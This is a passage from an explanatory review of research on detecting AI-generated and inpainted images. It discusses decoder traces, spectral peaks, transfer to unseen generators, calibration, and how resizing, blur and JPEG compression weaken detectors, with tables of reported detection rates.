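| Edited share of the picture | Standard edits flagged by B-Free | Edits with restored backgrounds flagged by B-Free |
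|---|---|---|
| 0–5% | 95% | 51% |
| 10–20% | 98% | 65% |
| 20–40% | 99.5% | 90% |
| Over 40% | 100% | 99% |

For the smallest edits, restoring the background lowered the detection rate by 44 percentage points. The edited area was identical in both versions, so its size cannot explain the gap, though small areas may well be hard to detect. B-Free must have detected many of the small standard edits from changes outside the edited area. For large edits, detection hardly depended on the background.

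The researchers then looked for properties of each picture that predicted whether B-Free would flag it. For standard edits, the best predictor was the amount of fine detail in the original photograph's background, which is unrelated to what the model added. After restoration, the best predictor was the size of the edit.

B-Free flagged 56% of edits that cover up to a fifth of the picture. This has been described as falling toward chance, which overstates the failure. B-Free wrongly flagged only about 2% of photographs, so random scores would have caught about 2% of the edits at the same threshold. On a balanced test of photographs and small edits, its accuracy would be about 77%. Small edits made up three quarters of the collection, however, and B-Free missed 44% of them.

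B-Free's results also help with the study's theoretical argument, which is that restoring the background makes detection harder for any possible detector. Nebioglu and colleagues measure the difference between photographs and edited pictures by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when two groups of images have the same distribution. It splits into two parts:

D(whole picture) = D + average D(edited area, given its background).

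Restoring the original pixels makes the first part zero, so the total falls as long as the second part grows by less than the first part shrank. The researchers found that this condition held for edits covering up to about 80% of a picture, a range that includes 99% of their collection.

On a balanced test, no detector can be more accurate than ½ + √(D/8), where D is the divergence. A divergence of 0.5 limits accuracy to 75%, and a divergence of 2 or more sets no limit. The argument therefore shows that restoration lowers an upper limit on accuracy, but it does not show that the limit is near 55%. B-Free reached 81.1% on the same collection, so the limit must be considerably higher. Most of the tested detectors failed to use evidence that was still in the pictures.

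### People also noticed the processing

Nebioglu and colleagues asked 153 people from ten countries to judge 20 pictures each as real or edited, without a time limit or feedback. Participants correctly identified 71.6% of the photographs, 63.8% of the standard edits and 56.2% of the edits with restored backgrounds. The difference between the two kinds of edit was statistically significant (p = 0.002).

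Participants labeled 56.2% of the edits with restored backgrounds as edited, nearly twice the 28.4% of untouched photographs they labeled that way. The paper compares 56.2% with 50% and concludes that people were close to guessing, but people who could not tell the difference would have labeled about 28% of the edits as edited too. A standard measure of discrimination, d′, accounts for how often people mislabel untouched photographs and equals zero when they cannot tell the two groups apart. It fell modestly, from 0.92 for the standard edits to 0.73 for those with restored backgrounds.

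Much of the loss in accuracy came from pictures of faces. When the edit did not touch the most noticeable part of the scene, accuracy on celebrity photographs fell from 70.6% to 55.1%, but on indoor scenes without faces it hardly changed, from 57.9% to 57.3%. Decoding can subtly distort a face that the user never asked the model to alter, and people notice small errors in faces. Some participants therefore seem to have recognised standard edits by the side effects of processing, as the detectors did.

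People did somewhat worse on the same pictures, but they still flagged more than half of the edits that the commercial services mostly missed. These results support a weaker conclusion than the authors' claim that human review offers no independent protection when detectors fail. People also raised far more false alarms than the services did, which would make them poor screeners of large collections.

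### Peaks and the wider decoder trace

A detector can work without the spectral peaks and still depend on the decoder, because the decoder leaves other traces too. Erasing the peaks doesn't undo the decoder's broader changes to fine detail, such as the loss of sensor noise, whereas restoring the original pixels removes both the peaks and those changes.

Only two deep detectors that worked well on unaltered images appear in both studies, but each fits this account. Corvi's detector lost about half of its detections when the researchers erased the peaks and 87% when they restored the background. B-Free lost 11% or 26% without the peaks, depending on the mask, and 33% with the restored background. The studies used different images and generators, so the sizes of these losses are not directly comparable. No one has published a test of DDA or the commercial services that removes only the peaks.

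Some of the evidence from Nebioglu and colleagues points to the broader changes. A simple linear classifier used only the background's average spectral curve, in which isolated peaks are blurred. It separated photographs from standard edits with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.612 for colour and 0.658 for texture. All the images were also JPEG files, so an eight-pixel pattern was not unique to the edited ones.

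Missing noise is probably only part of the trace. In another control, the researchers replaced the background's noise with artificial noise resembling a camera's. The accuracy of Corvi's detector fell only to 83.3%, compared with 55.4% with the original pixels. The researchers attribute the difference to details that artificial noise does not reproduce, such as a particular sensor's fixed pattern and the exact traces of earlier JPEG compression.

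A comparison of four inpainting models also supports this. The more a model changed the background outside the edited area, the more accurate Corvi's detector was on its standard edits: 95.1% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 91.7% for SDXL, 88.2% for FLUX.1 and 54.8% for RePaint, which left the background unchanged. Four models are too few to establish a general rule, and they differ in other ways too. But Mareen and colleagues also found FLUX.1 harder to detect. B-Free's AUC was between 0.85 and 0.88 on FLUX.1's fully regenerated edits of ordinary objects, compared with 1.00 on those of Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL.

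Some successful detectors don't depend on the decoder trace. *Simplicity Prevails* (2026) tested linear probes, which are simple classifiers attached to a large pretrained image network with fixed weights. It trained them on photographs and Stable Diffusion 1.4 images. Probes on four recent networks flagged 0.4% to 17% of autoencoder copies, while DDA flagged 68% to 99.7%.

Yet the best of these probes, on the DINOv3 network, averaged 94.0% accuracy on four collections of pictures from social media and online forums, compared with 85.0% for DDA. The probe must have recognised those images by something other than a trace that any autoencoder copy carries. It was weaker on local edits, flagging between 45% and 61% of them. The paper suggests this is because the network combines information from the whole picture, so the unaltered part outweighs the small edited area.

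These probes miss the copies partly because of how researchers train them, not because the network discards the trace. In *Déjà VAE*, Pandey (2026) also used DINOv3 and found that probes trained on generated images flagged only 15–25% of autoencoder copies. Small classifiers trained on the copies themselves flagged 50% using the network's final layer and 98% using its intermediate layers. A detector built on this network can therefore depend heavily on the decoder trace or make little use of it.

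Pandey also found that part of the trace is specific to one exact decoder. The test works because an image produced by a decoder changes very little when the same autoencoder copies it, while a photograph changes more. Pandey measured this change with DINOv3 and set a threshold that gave 5% false alarms. The method caught 94–100% of images from four versions of Stable Diffusion, including SDXL, when it used the exact decoder that had made them, but only 7–42% when it used nearly identical decoders.

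The most striking case was SDXL, whose official release includes two versions of the autoencoder with slightly different weights. In the main comparison, the method caught 7% of the SDXL images with one version and 100% with the other. Pandey identified the matching version only after the first had failed, but it remained the best of eight autoencoders when the photographs in the comparison were prepared differently. The sequence of enlargements determines where peaks can appear, so small changes in the weights should not affect those possible positions. The method must therefore have responded to something more specific than the position of the peaks, and a detector that learned such a cue could lose it when a developer updates the decoder.

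## Why do detectors fail on generators they were not trained on?

An unseen generator may not leave the artifact that a detector learned. The detector may also classify every unfamiliar image as real, or depend on an artifact specific to one decoder. Researchers have found evidence for all three explanations, and more than one can apply to the same detector. Most released detectors miss the majority of images from current generators, but a few do much better. Retraining on images from a single recent generator helps many detectors.

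### The learned mark is missing

Most pixel-space diffusion models leave few or no spectral peaks in their images, so a detector that learned to use the peaks in GAN images should do badly on them. Ricker and colleagues tested this on generated images of bedrooms, using existing detectors trained on GAN images. At a 1% false-alarm rate, Wang and colleagues' detector caught 74.3% of the images from five GANs but only 9.0% of those from five diffusion models.

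The results for individual generators fit the explanation less well. Gragnaniello and colleagues' detector did best on LDM, the only one of the five diffusion models with a clear grid, catching 42.1% of its images compared with only 5.2% of ADM's. But it caught 39.1% of the images from DDPM, which have almost no visible grid, so it must respond to something besides peaks.

*On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models* compares more generators, looking at both the frequency spectra of their images and how well a detector recognizes them. Corvi and his co-authors used the same detector, trained on ProGAN. They cropped, shrank and recompressed both the photographs and the generated images so that the detector could not tell them apart by file format.

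| Generator | Peaks in average spectrum | AUC | Accuracy at the usual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | Strong | 99.1% | 79.0% |
| StyleGAN2 | Strong | 94.8% | 63.3% |
| Stable Diffusion | Strong | 93.7% | 58.1% |
| GLIDE | Strong | 90.0% | 51.8% |
| Latent Diffusion | Strong | 89.4% | 52.4% |
| ADM | Weak | 77.2% | 50.6% |
| DALL·E 2 | Weak | 64.4% | 50.0% |

The two generators with weak peaks have the lowest AUC, as the explanation predicts. Yet accuracy is also close to chance for several generators with strong peaks. The detector usually scored images from these generators higher than photographs, but the scores were still below the threshold of 0.5.

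Corvi and his co-authors tried to correct this with Platt scaling, which converts a score s into a probability 1/(1 + e^(−(as + b))) and fits a and b to a few labelled examples. When a is positive, this amounts to moving the threshold to s = −b/a. They averaged the scores of two detectors, one trained on ProGAN and the other on Latent Diffusion, and fitted a and b to two real and two generated images per generator. Average accuracy rose from 64.5% to 87.8%. Accuracy was still only 70.8% on ADM and 66.9% on DALL·E 2, because a new threshold can't separate real from generated images when their scores overlap.

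A misplaced threshold can also make newer detectors seem to transfer worse than they do. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) reports results for Effort, a detector trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images. Recalibration raised its average accuracy over eight generators from 91.4% to 96.6%, and its accuracy on the generator where it had been weakest from 78.8% to 96.6%.

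Diffusion models also differ from one another. The detector trained on Latent Diffusion was 99.7% accurate on Stable Diffusion, whose images have very similar artifacts, but 52.9% accurate on ADM and 50.4% on DALL·E 2. Ricker and colleagues found much better transfer with a detector trained only on ADM, which caught more than 90% of the images from each of the other four diffusion models at a 1% false-alarm rate. However, all of their generators were trained on the same bedroom photographs, so the test changed the generator without also changing the subjects or kinds of photograph.

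### Unfamiliar images count as real

*Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023) showed that Wang and colleagues' ProGAN-trained detector labels nearly all images from unfamiliar kinds of generator as real. In the LDM test, it correctly identified 99.6% of the photographs but only 3.1% of the LDM images. It detected 4.7% of ADM images and 4.9% of images from DALL·E Mini, an autoregressive generator.

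"Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models" argues that a detector trained on GAN images learns what those images look like and nothing about photographs, because checking for one GAN artifact is easier than learning all the ways a picture can be real. The "real" class then becomes a "sink class" for everything without that artifact, including images from other generators that don't leave it.

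Suppose a detector multiplies the strength of the GAN mark by 6, subtracts 3 and converts the result into a probability that the image is generated. A ProGAN image with a mark of strength 1 gets 0.95, and a photograph with no mark gets 0.05. An image from a diffusion model may have a strong mark of its own, but the detector gives that mark no weight, so the image also gets 0.05.

Ojha and colleagues also plotted the detector's internal features in two dimensions. The ProGAN images formed a tight cluster. The training photographs, new photographs and LDM images were mixed together in a second, looser cluster. Such a plot discards most of the information in the features, so it is weaker evidence than the error rates.

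The researchers suspected that the GAN mark was the periodic pattern in the spectrum, because their average spectra for ADM and LDM images lacked it. But two other teams found peaks in the spectra of LDM images, so the pattern may be present there but too weak or too different for the detector to recognize.

To fix this, they took the features from CLIP, a network trained to match 400 million images with their captions, instead of learning them by training a network to detect generated images. CLIP's weights stay frozen, and it converts each picture into a list of 768 numbers. One version of the detector compares this list with the lists for known ProGAN images and photographs, and assigns the picture the label of the nearest ones. The other version trains a single linear layer on the lists.

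| Method, using only ProGAN images and photographs | LDM | ADM | DALL·E Mini | Average of 19 test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' detector | 51.3% | 51.9% | 52.3% | 64.7% |
| The same, with the best threshold for each test set | 63.2% | 65.2% | 60.1% | 76.3% |
| CLIP with all its weights retrained | 50.7% | 50.7% | 53.2% | 60.6% |
| Frozen CLIP, nearest neighbours | 91.3% | 71.1% | 81.5% | 84.3% |
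| Frozen CLIP, linear layer | 94.2% | 70.0% | 86.8% | 81.4% |

Choosing the threshold on the test images helped Wang and colleagues' detector but left it far behind, so the threshold was only part of its problem. Retraining CLIP on ProGAN images, rather than keeping it frozen, removed its advantage, which supports the claim that training had made the detector rely on a narrow cue. Freezing the weights isn't sufficient, because a frozen ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet did not transfer nearly as well. The experiment does not identify which differences between photographs and generated images CLIP's features preserve.

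The argument predicts the same failure whichever family of generators a detector is trained on. Ojha and colleagues found this failure when they trained the conventional network on LDM. Its mean average precision on GANs was only 60.2%, compared with 97.3% for the linear layer on frozen CLIP. But the detector that Ricker and colleagues trained on diffusion models transferred well to GANs. They argue that transfer fails only from GANs to diffusion models, because a detector trained on GANs learns their prominent marks instead of the subtler differences that both families share. However, they trained on five diffusion models instead of one and tested on a single subject, and either choice could have made transfer easier.

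### The mark belongs to one exact decoder

Two latent diffusion models may leave different decoder traces. Pandey's *Déjà VAE* tests how specific these traces are, using the fact that an autoencoder changes its own decoder's output less than it changes a photograph when reconstructing them.

The effect resembles rounding. Rounding 47 to the nearest ten gives 50, and rounding again to the nearest ten changes nothing. But rounding 50 to the nearest multiple of eight gives 48, because 50 is not a value the new rule can produce. A photograph is like the original 47, because no decoder produced it.

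The method takes a crop of at most 256 by 256 pixels from the centre of the image and makes an autoencoder copy of it without resizing. DINOv3, with its weights frozen, then converts both the crop and its copy into lists of numbers. If φ(v) is the list for crop v and R(v) is the copy, the score is

s(v) = −log(1 − cos(φ(v), φ(R(v)))),

where cos measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. A cosine of 0.99 gives a score of 4.6, and a cosine of 0.90 gives 2.3. A higher score means that the image changed less and is more likely to be generated. This version needs no training, and photographs alone set its threshold.

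DINOv3 processes an image in 24 layers, and the AUC depends on which layer the detector uses. On GenImage, a collection of images from eight older generators, the AUC was 0.78 at layer 16 but only 0.52 at the final layer, which detectors usually use. At layer 16, it was 0.89 for each of the three generators that share the first Stable Diffusion autoencoder, but 0.63 for ADM and 0.47 for BigGAN, which have no autoencoder.

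Pandey also trained small classifiers on DINOv3's middle layers without using any generated images. The training set contained 5,000 photographs, their autoencoder copies labelled as generated, and blurred versions of the photographs labelled as real. The blurred versions discourage the classifier from treating every blurry image as generated. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the better classifier detected 87.5% of GenImage's generated images, compared with 85.3% for SimLBR, which also uses DINOv3 but was trained on 162,000 generated images.

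Pandey compared decoders using the untrained score on Synthbuster, a collection of images from nine known generators. Each image was made from a description of a particular photograph. For each generator, Pandey copied 200 of its images and 200 photographs with a range of autoencoders. The photographs had to be the same size as the generated images, so Pandey ran the test twice, once with shrunken photographs and once with cropped ones. For each version, the table gives the share of generated images detected when 5% of photographs were wrongly flagged.

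| Generator | Exact decoder (shrunken / cropped) | Near-identical decoder (shrunken / cropped) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.3 | 99.5% / 100% | 21.0% / 16.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 99.0% / 100% | 26.0% / 16.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 95.0% / 94.5% | 16.0% / 42.0% |
| SDXL | 100% / 100% | 7.0% / 30.5% |

Stable Diffusion 2 uses the same encoder as Stable Diffusion 1.3 and 1.4, and its decoder is a fine-tuned version of theirs. This fine-tuning was enough to remove most of the signal.

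Before scoring any images, Pandey wrote down a prediction for each of these generators, and the one for SDXL failed. No autoencoder in the original set caught more than 12% of the SDXL images. Pandey then found a likely reason in Synthbuster's records, which list settings from the software of Stability AI, SDXL's developer. That software uses the autoencoder stored inside the main model file, which is the second of two versions in SDXL's official release. The weights of the two decoders differ by at most 0.042, yet the second version caught every SDXL image and at most 23.5% of any other generator's images in the test with shrunken photographs. Pandey found this explanation only after the prediction failed, but such a selective match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

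DALL·E 3 gave no such match. Pandey predicted that OpenAI's released DALL·E 3 decoder would give a strong signal and the Stable Diffusion decoders a weak one. With shrunken photographs, OpenAI's decoder detected 34.5% of the images, barely more than the 32.5% detected with Stable Diffusion 2's decoder. With cropped photographs, it detected 38.0%, while the unrelated first SDXL autoencoder detected 78.5%. The released decoder adds random noise at each of its two steps, so it would not reproduce an image exactly even if it were the decoder that made it. This might explain the weak result, but Pandey did not test it, and OpenAI's service may have used a different decoder.

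Even for Stable Diffusion, a high detection rate doesn't by itself identify the decoder that made an image. With cropped photographs, the first SDXL autoencoder gave a detection rate of 81% on Stable Diffusion 2's images, although the exact decoder was still the best of the eight for all four Stable Diffusion versions.

Trained detectors seem to depend less on the exact decoder than the untrained score does. When Pandey retrained the classifiers on copies from the older Stable Diffusion decoder, detection of Stable Diffusion 1.3 and 1.4 on Synthbuster rose by 5 to 8 points, and detection of Stable Diffusion 2 fell by about 2. Both changes are in the predicted direction but small compared with the gaps in the table. A decoder update could therefore disable a method that relies on re-encoding an image but do much less harm to a trained classifier.

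### Results on current generators

In *DailyBench*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 released detectors and one of their own, FPD, on images from seven recent generators. Many of the released detectors score above 90% on GenImage. In the table, UniFD is the frozen-CLIP detector of Ojha and colleagues, DINO-Det uses a large version of DINOv3, and the last row is the average over the seven tests.

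| Share flagged as generated | UniFD | ForgeLens | B-Free | PROBE | DINO-Det | FPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2.7% | 0.2% | 55.7% | 96.7% | 73.9% | 81.3% |
| FLUX.1 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 8.5% | 19.2% | 86.8% | 88.9% |
| FLUX.2 | 0.5% | 25.1% | 5.4% | 28.7% | 51.5% | 68.8% |
| Z-Image | 1.0% | 0.2% | 37.3% | 71.6% | 57.3% | 76.4% |
| Qwen-Image | 0.5% | 7.4% | 2.8% | 77.4% | 58.9% | 77.3% |
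| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 42.5% | 29.4% | 33.0% |
| GPT-Image 2 (OpenAI) | 0.0% | 98.9% | 0.7% | 36.1% | 54.4% | 59.0% |
| Photographs | 1.1% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 12.0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |

UniFD labelled almost everything as real, which is the failure it was designed to prevent. Its frozen features helped on generators from 2021 and 2022 but did not keep it useful after that. ForgeLens detected nearly every image from GPT-Image 2 and none from Nano Banana 2, so an average over generators would describe neither result. The commercial sets are relatively small, so their figures are less precise.

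DINO-Det and FPD transferred best, but they missed about two thirds or more of the Nano Banana 2 images, and their false-alarm rates are too high for screening large numbers of uploads. Tan and colleagues' detector caught 59% to 91% of the generated images, depending on the generator, but also flagged 38% of the photographs as AI-generated.

Jiang and colleagues retrained detectors on 24,000 photographs and images from one recent generator, Qwen-Image. Average accuracy over the seven generators rose from 49.8% to 79.0% for UniFD, from 52.7% to 91.8% for B-Free and from 79.8% to 96.0% for FPD. A detector that was perfect on Qwen-Image and at chance on the other six would average 57%, so most of this gain must come from generators outside the training set. On older collections of web images, however, the retrained B-Free was 54.5% accurate and FPD 85.0%. Those collections differ in their photographs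 and processing as well as their generators.

Ding and colleagues found even weaker results when they ran 15 released detectors on images from their 26 generators from 2025 and 2026. None ranked the images better than Wang and colleagues' detector, which had an average precision of only 59.2%. Three flagged at most 0.2% of the generated images.

When they retrained detectors on those generators and tested them on DailyBench, some made the opposite error and classified real photographs as generated. LTD, another detector built on a large pretrained network, recognised 76.4% of the photographs in their own collection but only 9.9% of those in DailyBench, where it flagged 94.0% of the generated images. Both collections took their photographs from the same public source. Detectors therefore do not always classify unfamiliar images as real, and they can fail on new photographs as well as new generators.

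Ding and colleagues' own detector transferred better to generators outside its training set. It was 74.0% accurate on FLUX.1 and 81.6% on Qwen-Image, while six other retrained detectors scored between 45% and 61%.

A detector's reported accuracy on unfamiliar generators also depends on how researchers choose its final version. In *Look Closer*, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and reported 61.3% accuracy on Midjourney with whole images but 95.6% with small patches. They warn that they chose the patch version by its average score on the test generators, an advantage a detector would not have with a new generator.

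Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, avoided this by choosing the version of their detector that did best on Chameleon, a separate collection of web images. However, image width alone separates real from generated images in Chameleon. They made small adjustments to DINOv3 and trained for one pass through the data. Their detector reached a mean AUC of 97.4% on 14 unseen generators. If the scores for real and generated images followed bell curves of equal width, it would detect about 86% of generated images at a 5% false alarm rate, provided the user could set the right threshold for each new source of images.

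## Why do resizing and compression weaken detection?

Resizing, blur and JPEG compression can make a detector miss generated images, even those from a generator it was trained on. They move or erase spectral peaks, remove fine detail from both photographs and generated images, and add new regular patterns. Several detectors from 2026 withstand mild processing, but heavy compression or several changes in a row still greatly reduce performance.

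### Resizing and blur

Resizing changes how many pixels each repeat of a pattern covers. Scaling an image's width and height by a factor of s moves a peak at f cycles per pixel to f/s. At three-quarters size, a pattern that repeated every eight pixels repeats every six, so its peak moves from 1/8 to 1/6.

The new grid still cannot represent frequencies above half a cycle per pixel. Good resizing software filters out any wave that would exceed that limit. Without the filter, the wave appears at a lower frequency. For example, a wave at 2/3 cycle per pixel produces the same pixel values as one at 1/3.

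| Original peak | At half size | At three-quarters size | At one and a half times the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 3/8 | Removed, or folded to 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1/2 | Removed, or folded to 0 | Removed, or folded to 1/3 | 1/3 |

The faint stripes in the earlier example have columns that alternate between 128.64 and 127.36. Averaging each pair of columns gives 128 everywhere. Keeping every second column gives 128.64 everywhere, a flat area that is very slightly too bright. The stripes disappear in both cases.

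A detector that measures fixed points in the spectrum can also miss peaks that survive resizing, because resizing moves them. Mandelli and colleagues' linear detector measured multiples of 1/8 cycle per pixel. When an image is shrunk to three-quarters size, only the peak that started at 3/8 falls on one of those points. A detector trained on pictures of many sizes could learn the other positions, but checking more positions would create more chances of a false alarm.

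Interpolation also leaves periodic marks, including on photographs. Suppose software enlarges a row of pixels by half, using linear interpolation. The new pixels fall at positions 0, 2/3, 4/3, 2 and so on in the old row. Every third new pixel falls at a whole-number position and copies one old pixel, while the others mix two old pixels in proportions of 1/3 and 2/3. If the sensor noise has a variance of 25, the copied pixels keep that variance, but the mixed ones have (1/9 + 4/9) × 25, or about 13.9. The noise is therefore stronger at every third pixel. Flat areas stay flat, so this pattern differs from the peak that zero insertion leaves, but a network that responds to local noise could mistake it for the mark of a generator.

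Blur weakens the peaks without moving them. A Gaussian blur of width σ pixels multiplies the strength of a wave at frequency f by e^(−2π²σ²f²). Stripes that repeat every four pixels keep 73% of their strength when σ is 0.5 and 6% when it is 1.5. Blur also removes sensor noise, so a blurred photograph lacks some of the detail that a decoder's output also lacks.

### JPEG compression

JPEG splits a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and applies a cosine transform to each, which gives 64 coefficients per block. It then rounds each coefficient c to a multiple of a step q:

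c′ = q · round(c/q).

A high-frequency coefficient of 6 rounds to 5 if the step is 5, and to 0 if the step is 20. The steps are generally larger for high frequencies, and they all grow as the quality setting falls. *FAIR* (Haque, Murshed and colleagues, 2026) describes compression as a low-pass filter that destroys fine texture.

The effect of compression on the faint stripes depends heavily on the quality setting. Their largest coefficient in each block is about 4.6. The table uses the quantization steps that common JPEG software assigns to this coefficient, and its last column adds random grain that typically shifts each pixel by five levels.

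| JPEG quality | Step | Coefficient in a flat area | Average coefficient over many grainy blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 6 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 90 | 12 | 0 | 4.6 |
| 75 | 31 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 61 | 0 | 0 |

At quality 90, rounding erases the stripes from a flat area but hardly weakens them in a grainy one. In some blocks, the grain pushes the coefficient past the rounding threshold. This happens more often in the direction of the stripes than against it, so the average over many blocks stays nearly the same. At quality 75, the rounding step is too large for this to happen often, and only about a tenth of the stripes' strength remains. An upsampling pattern can survive light compression almost intact and then disappear over a fairly small range of quality settings.

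JPEG rounds each eight-pixel block separately, which can leave small jumps where blocks meet. These jumps create peaks at the same frequencies as a decoder that enlarges its code eightfold, so a compressed photograph can resemble a generated image at those frequencies. If a website shrinks a generated image to three-quarters size and then saves it as a JPEG, the upsampling pattern repeats every six pixels and the new JPEG grid every eight. If the image was already a JPEG, its old grid also shrinks to six pixels and overlaps the upsampling pattern.

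These block edges may explain a result from Haque and colleagues. They retrained the final layer of PatchCraft, a detector that compares the texture of small patches, with extra information about scene layout that was used only during training. Retraining raised accuracy by 18.55 percentage points at quality 95 but lowered it at quality 50. The researchers think it made PatchCraft more sensitive to large-scale structure, and so to the false edges between blocks. But the same training improved another detector, AIDE, at every quality setting.

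### Losses in detectors that use the decoder trace

Processing should especially harm a method that tests whether an image is the direct output of a decoder. Pandey measured this using the classifiers trained on photographs and their autoencoder copies. One version receives only the image's DINOv3 features. The paired version also receives the change in those features when an autoencoder copies the image. Pandey compared these classifiers with SimLBR, which takes its features from DINOv3's final layer and depends more on the content of the picture.

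The test used 450 images from three generators and 300 photographs. For each kind of processing, Pandey reset the threshold to give 5% false alarms on photographs processed the same way. The paired version caught 97.4% of the unprocessed generated images. Shrinking the images to three-quarters size lowered that rate by only 2.7 points, but shrinking followed by JPEG compression at quality 75 lowered it by 19.0. The same combination lowered the image-only version's rate by 22.5 points. SimLBR caught fewer of the unprocessed images, 90.0%, but its rate stayed between 87.3% and 91.8% under every kind of processing tested.

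Enlarging the images by half lowered the paired version's score by 24.5 points and the image-only version's by 2.2. This fits the idea behind the paired method. Enlargement keeps most of the visible detail but puts it on a new pixel grid, so the decoder could no longer have produced the picture directly, and copying the picture changes it more.

In a separate test on 1,600 generated images, Pandey applied a mild blur (σ between 0.5 and 1.5) and left the threshold unchanged. Detection fell from 87.9% to 61.1% for the image-only version, from 78.1% to 55.6% for the paired version and from 85.8% to 77.7% for SimLBR. With either a resize and JPEG compression or a mild blur, Pandey's classifiers lost 19 to 27 percentage points, and SimLBR lost about 8 at most.

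The blur result is partly a side effect of reducing false alarms. Pandey added blurred photographs to the training set as real examples, which cut the share of blurred photographs that the image-only version flagged from 29.8% to 5.0%. But a classifier trained to label blurred photographs as real may also label blurred generated images as real.

Compression also raises the false alarm rate unless the threshold is adjusted. With the threshold set on unprocessed photographs, Pandey's classifiers flagged 14.9% to 18.6% of photographs saved at JPEG quality 75, instead of the intended 5%. A website that receives both original and recompressed photographs would need either a separate threshold for each or a detector whose scores shift less under compression.

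Pictures collected from the web show a similar pattern. In the Chameleon collection, the paired version caught 75% of the generated images whose width and height were both multiples of 64, as is common for images straight from a generator. It caught only 42% of those with a side that was not a multiple of eight, which someone had almost certainly resized. SimLBR caught 87% and 83% of the two groups, respectively. The groups may also come from different generators, so resizing may not explain the whole gap.

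### How other detectors respond

*Learning Continuous Source Responses for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) compares five detectors on 20 sets of images from AIGIBench, a public collection. The detectors are UniFD, which uses frozen CLIP; DRCT and DDA, which were trained on reconstructions of photographs; GAPL, from 2026; and CuRe, the paper's own method. The comparison changes one kind of processing at a time and keeps each detector's original threshold. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on photographs and on generated images.

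| Processing | UniFD | DRCT | DDA | GAPL | CuRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 73.4% | 85.0% | 91.3% | 92.8% |
| JPEG quality 70 | 73.2% | 71.1% | 77.2% | 85.8% | 92.7% |
| JPEG quality 30 | 64.8% | 64.7% | 70.5% | 74.7% | 90.4% |
| Half size | 71.2% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 92.7% | 92.2% |
| One and a half times the size | 71.5% | 68.3% | 86.9% | 85.7% | 92.9% |
| Blur, σ = 1 | 71.3% | 74.9% | 82.0% | 91.6% | 91.2% |
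| Blur, σ = 2 | 74.5% | 63.9% | 70.0% | 84.5% | 90.4% |

DDA's results fit the mechanism well. Shrinking, blur and compression all remove fine detail and lower its accuracy, while enlargement removes much less and raises its accuracy slightly. GAPL, by contrast, improves when images are reduced to half size and loses 5.6 points when they are enlarged. It must therefore use evidence that survives shrinking, even though heavy compression lowers its accuracy by more than 16 points. A detector's response to one kind of processing therefore does not reliably predict its response to another.

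CuRe is by far the most stable, but its developers ran the comparison, and the detectors were not all trained on the same images. Its accuracy is lower on RealChain, where half of the images have gone through a chain of several changes. It averaged 79.7% there, still well above DDA's 67.9% and GAPL's 62.8%. RealChain also contains images from different generators, so processing alone may not explain the lower scores.

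A second comparison found smaller losses for DDA. In *Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on GenImage under fourteen kinds and strengths of processing, again applied one at a time. DDA's balanced accuracy was 91.7% before processing and averaged 90.6% afterwards. GAPL fell from 95.6% to an average of 91.7%, and PRL, the researchers' own detector, fell from 96.8% to 92.1%. PRL was the most accurate at every enlargement but less accurate than both DDA and GAPL at half size and at JPEG qualities below 80.

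Averaging obscures some large losses, such as about 15 points for GAPL under the strongest blur. Even so, DDA, GAPL, PRL and CuRe all withstand mild processing in at least one of these comparisons, so a single resize or light compression no longer defeats detectors in general. This robustness does not show that a detector recognises invented content. Hive Moderation, for example, withstood blur but missed most edits once researchers had restored the original background.

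Small edits are harder to detect after compression. Wang, Li and colleagues also tested detectors on AutoSplice, a collection of photographs in which generated content replaces one region. When JPEG quality dropped from 100 to 75, PRL's balanced accuracy fell from 86.5% to 80.4% and DDA's from 73.1% to 70.9%. C2P-CLIP's fell from 75.6% to 51.8%, close to chance.

### Training on processed images

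The usual remedy is augmentation with random resizing, blur and compression, applied to photographs and generated images alike.

Augmentation works by making fragile cues unreliable during training. In the earlier example, the detector's error on generated images fell to 0.01 once it had learned the spectral peak. A second cue that also appears in every generated image would then get a training signal of only 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005.

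Now suppose that random processing erases the peak from half of the generated images but leaves the second cue intact. The images without a peak are now all the photographs and half of the generated images, a ratio of two to one. A detector that uses only the peak can at best give each of these images a 1/3 probability of being generated, which is an error of 2/3 on the generated ones. Generated images without a peak make up a quarter of the training set, so the signal for the second cue rises to about 0.25 × 2/3 = 0.17, more than thirty times as large as before. To reduce its errors much further, the detector has to learn the second cue. Augmentation only helps in this way if there is a cue that survives the processing, which is probably why it hurt Wang, Wang and colleagues' 2020 detector on SAN's enlarged photographs.

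Pandey also retrained the classifiers on images that had gone through random JPEG compression and resizing. They adapted to these kinds of processing but did not become reliable on web images. The paired version's detection rate rose from 72.9% to 85.3% on enlarged images and from 78.4% to 83.3% on images that had been shrunk and compressed. On Chameleon, its rate barely changed, from 49.2% to 48.1%, and on the Chameleon images that looked untouched, it fell from 75% to 58%. With the threshold fixed, the false alarm rate on resized photographs nearly doubled, from 6.4% to 11.2% at half size and from 7.0% to 12.8% at one and a half times the size.

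### The NTIRE 2026 challenge

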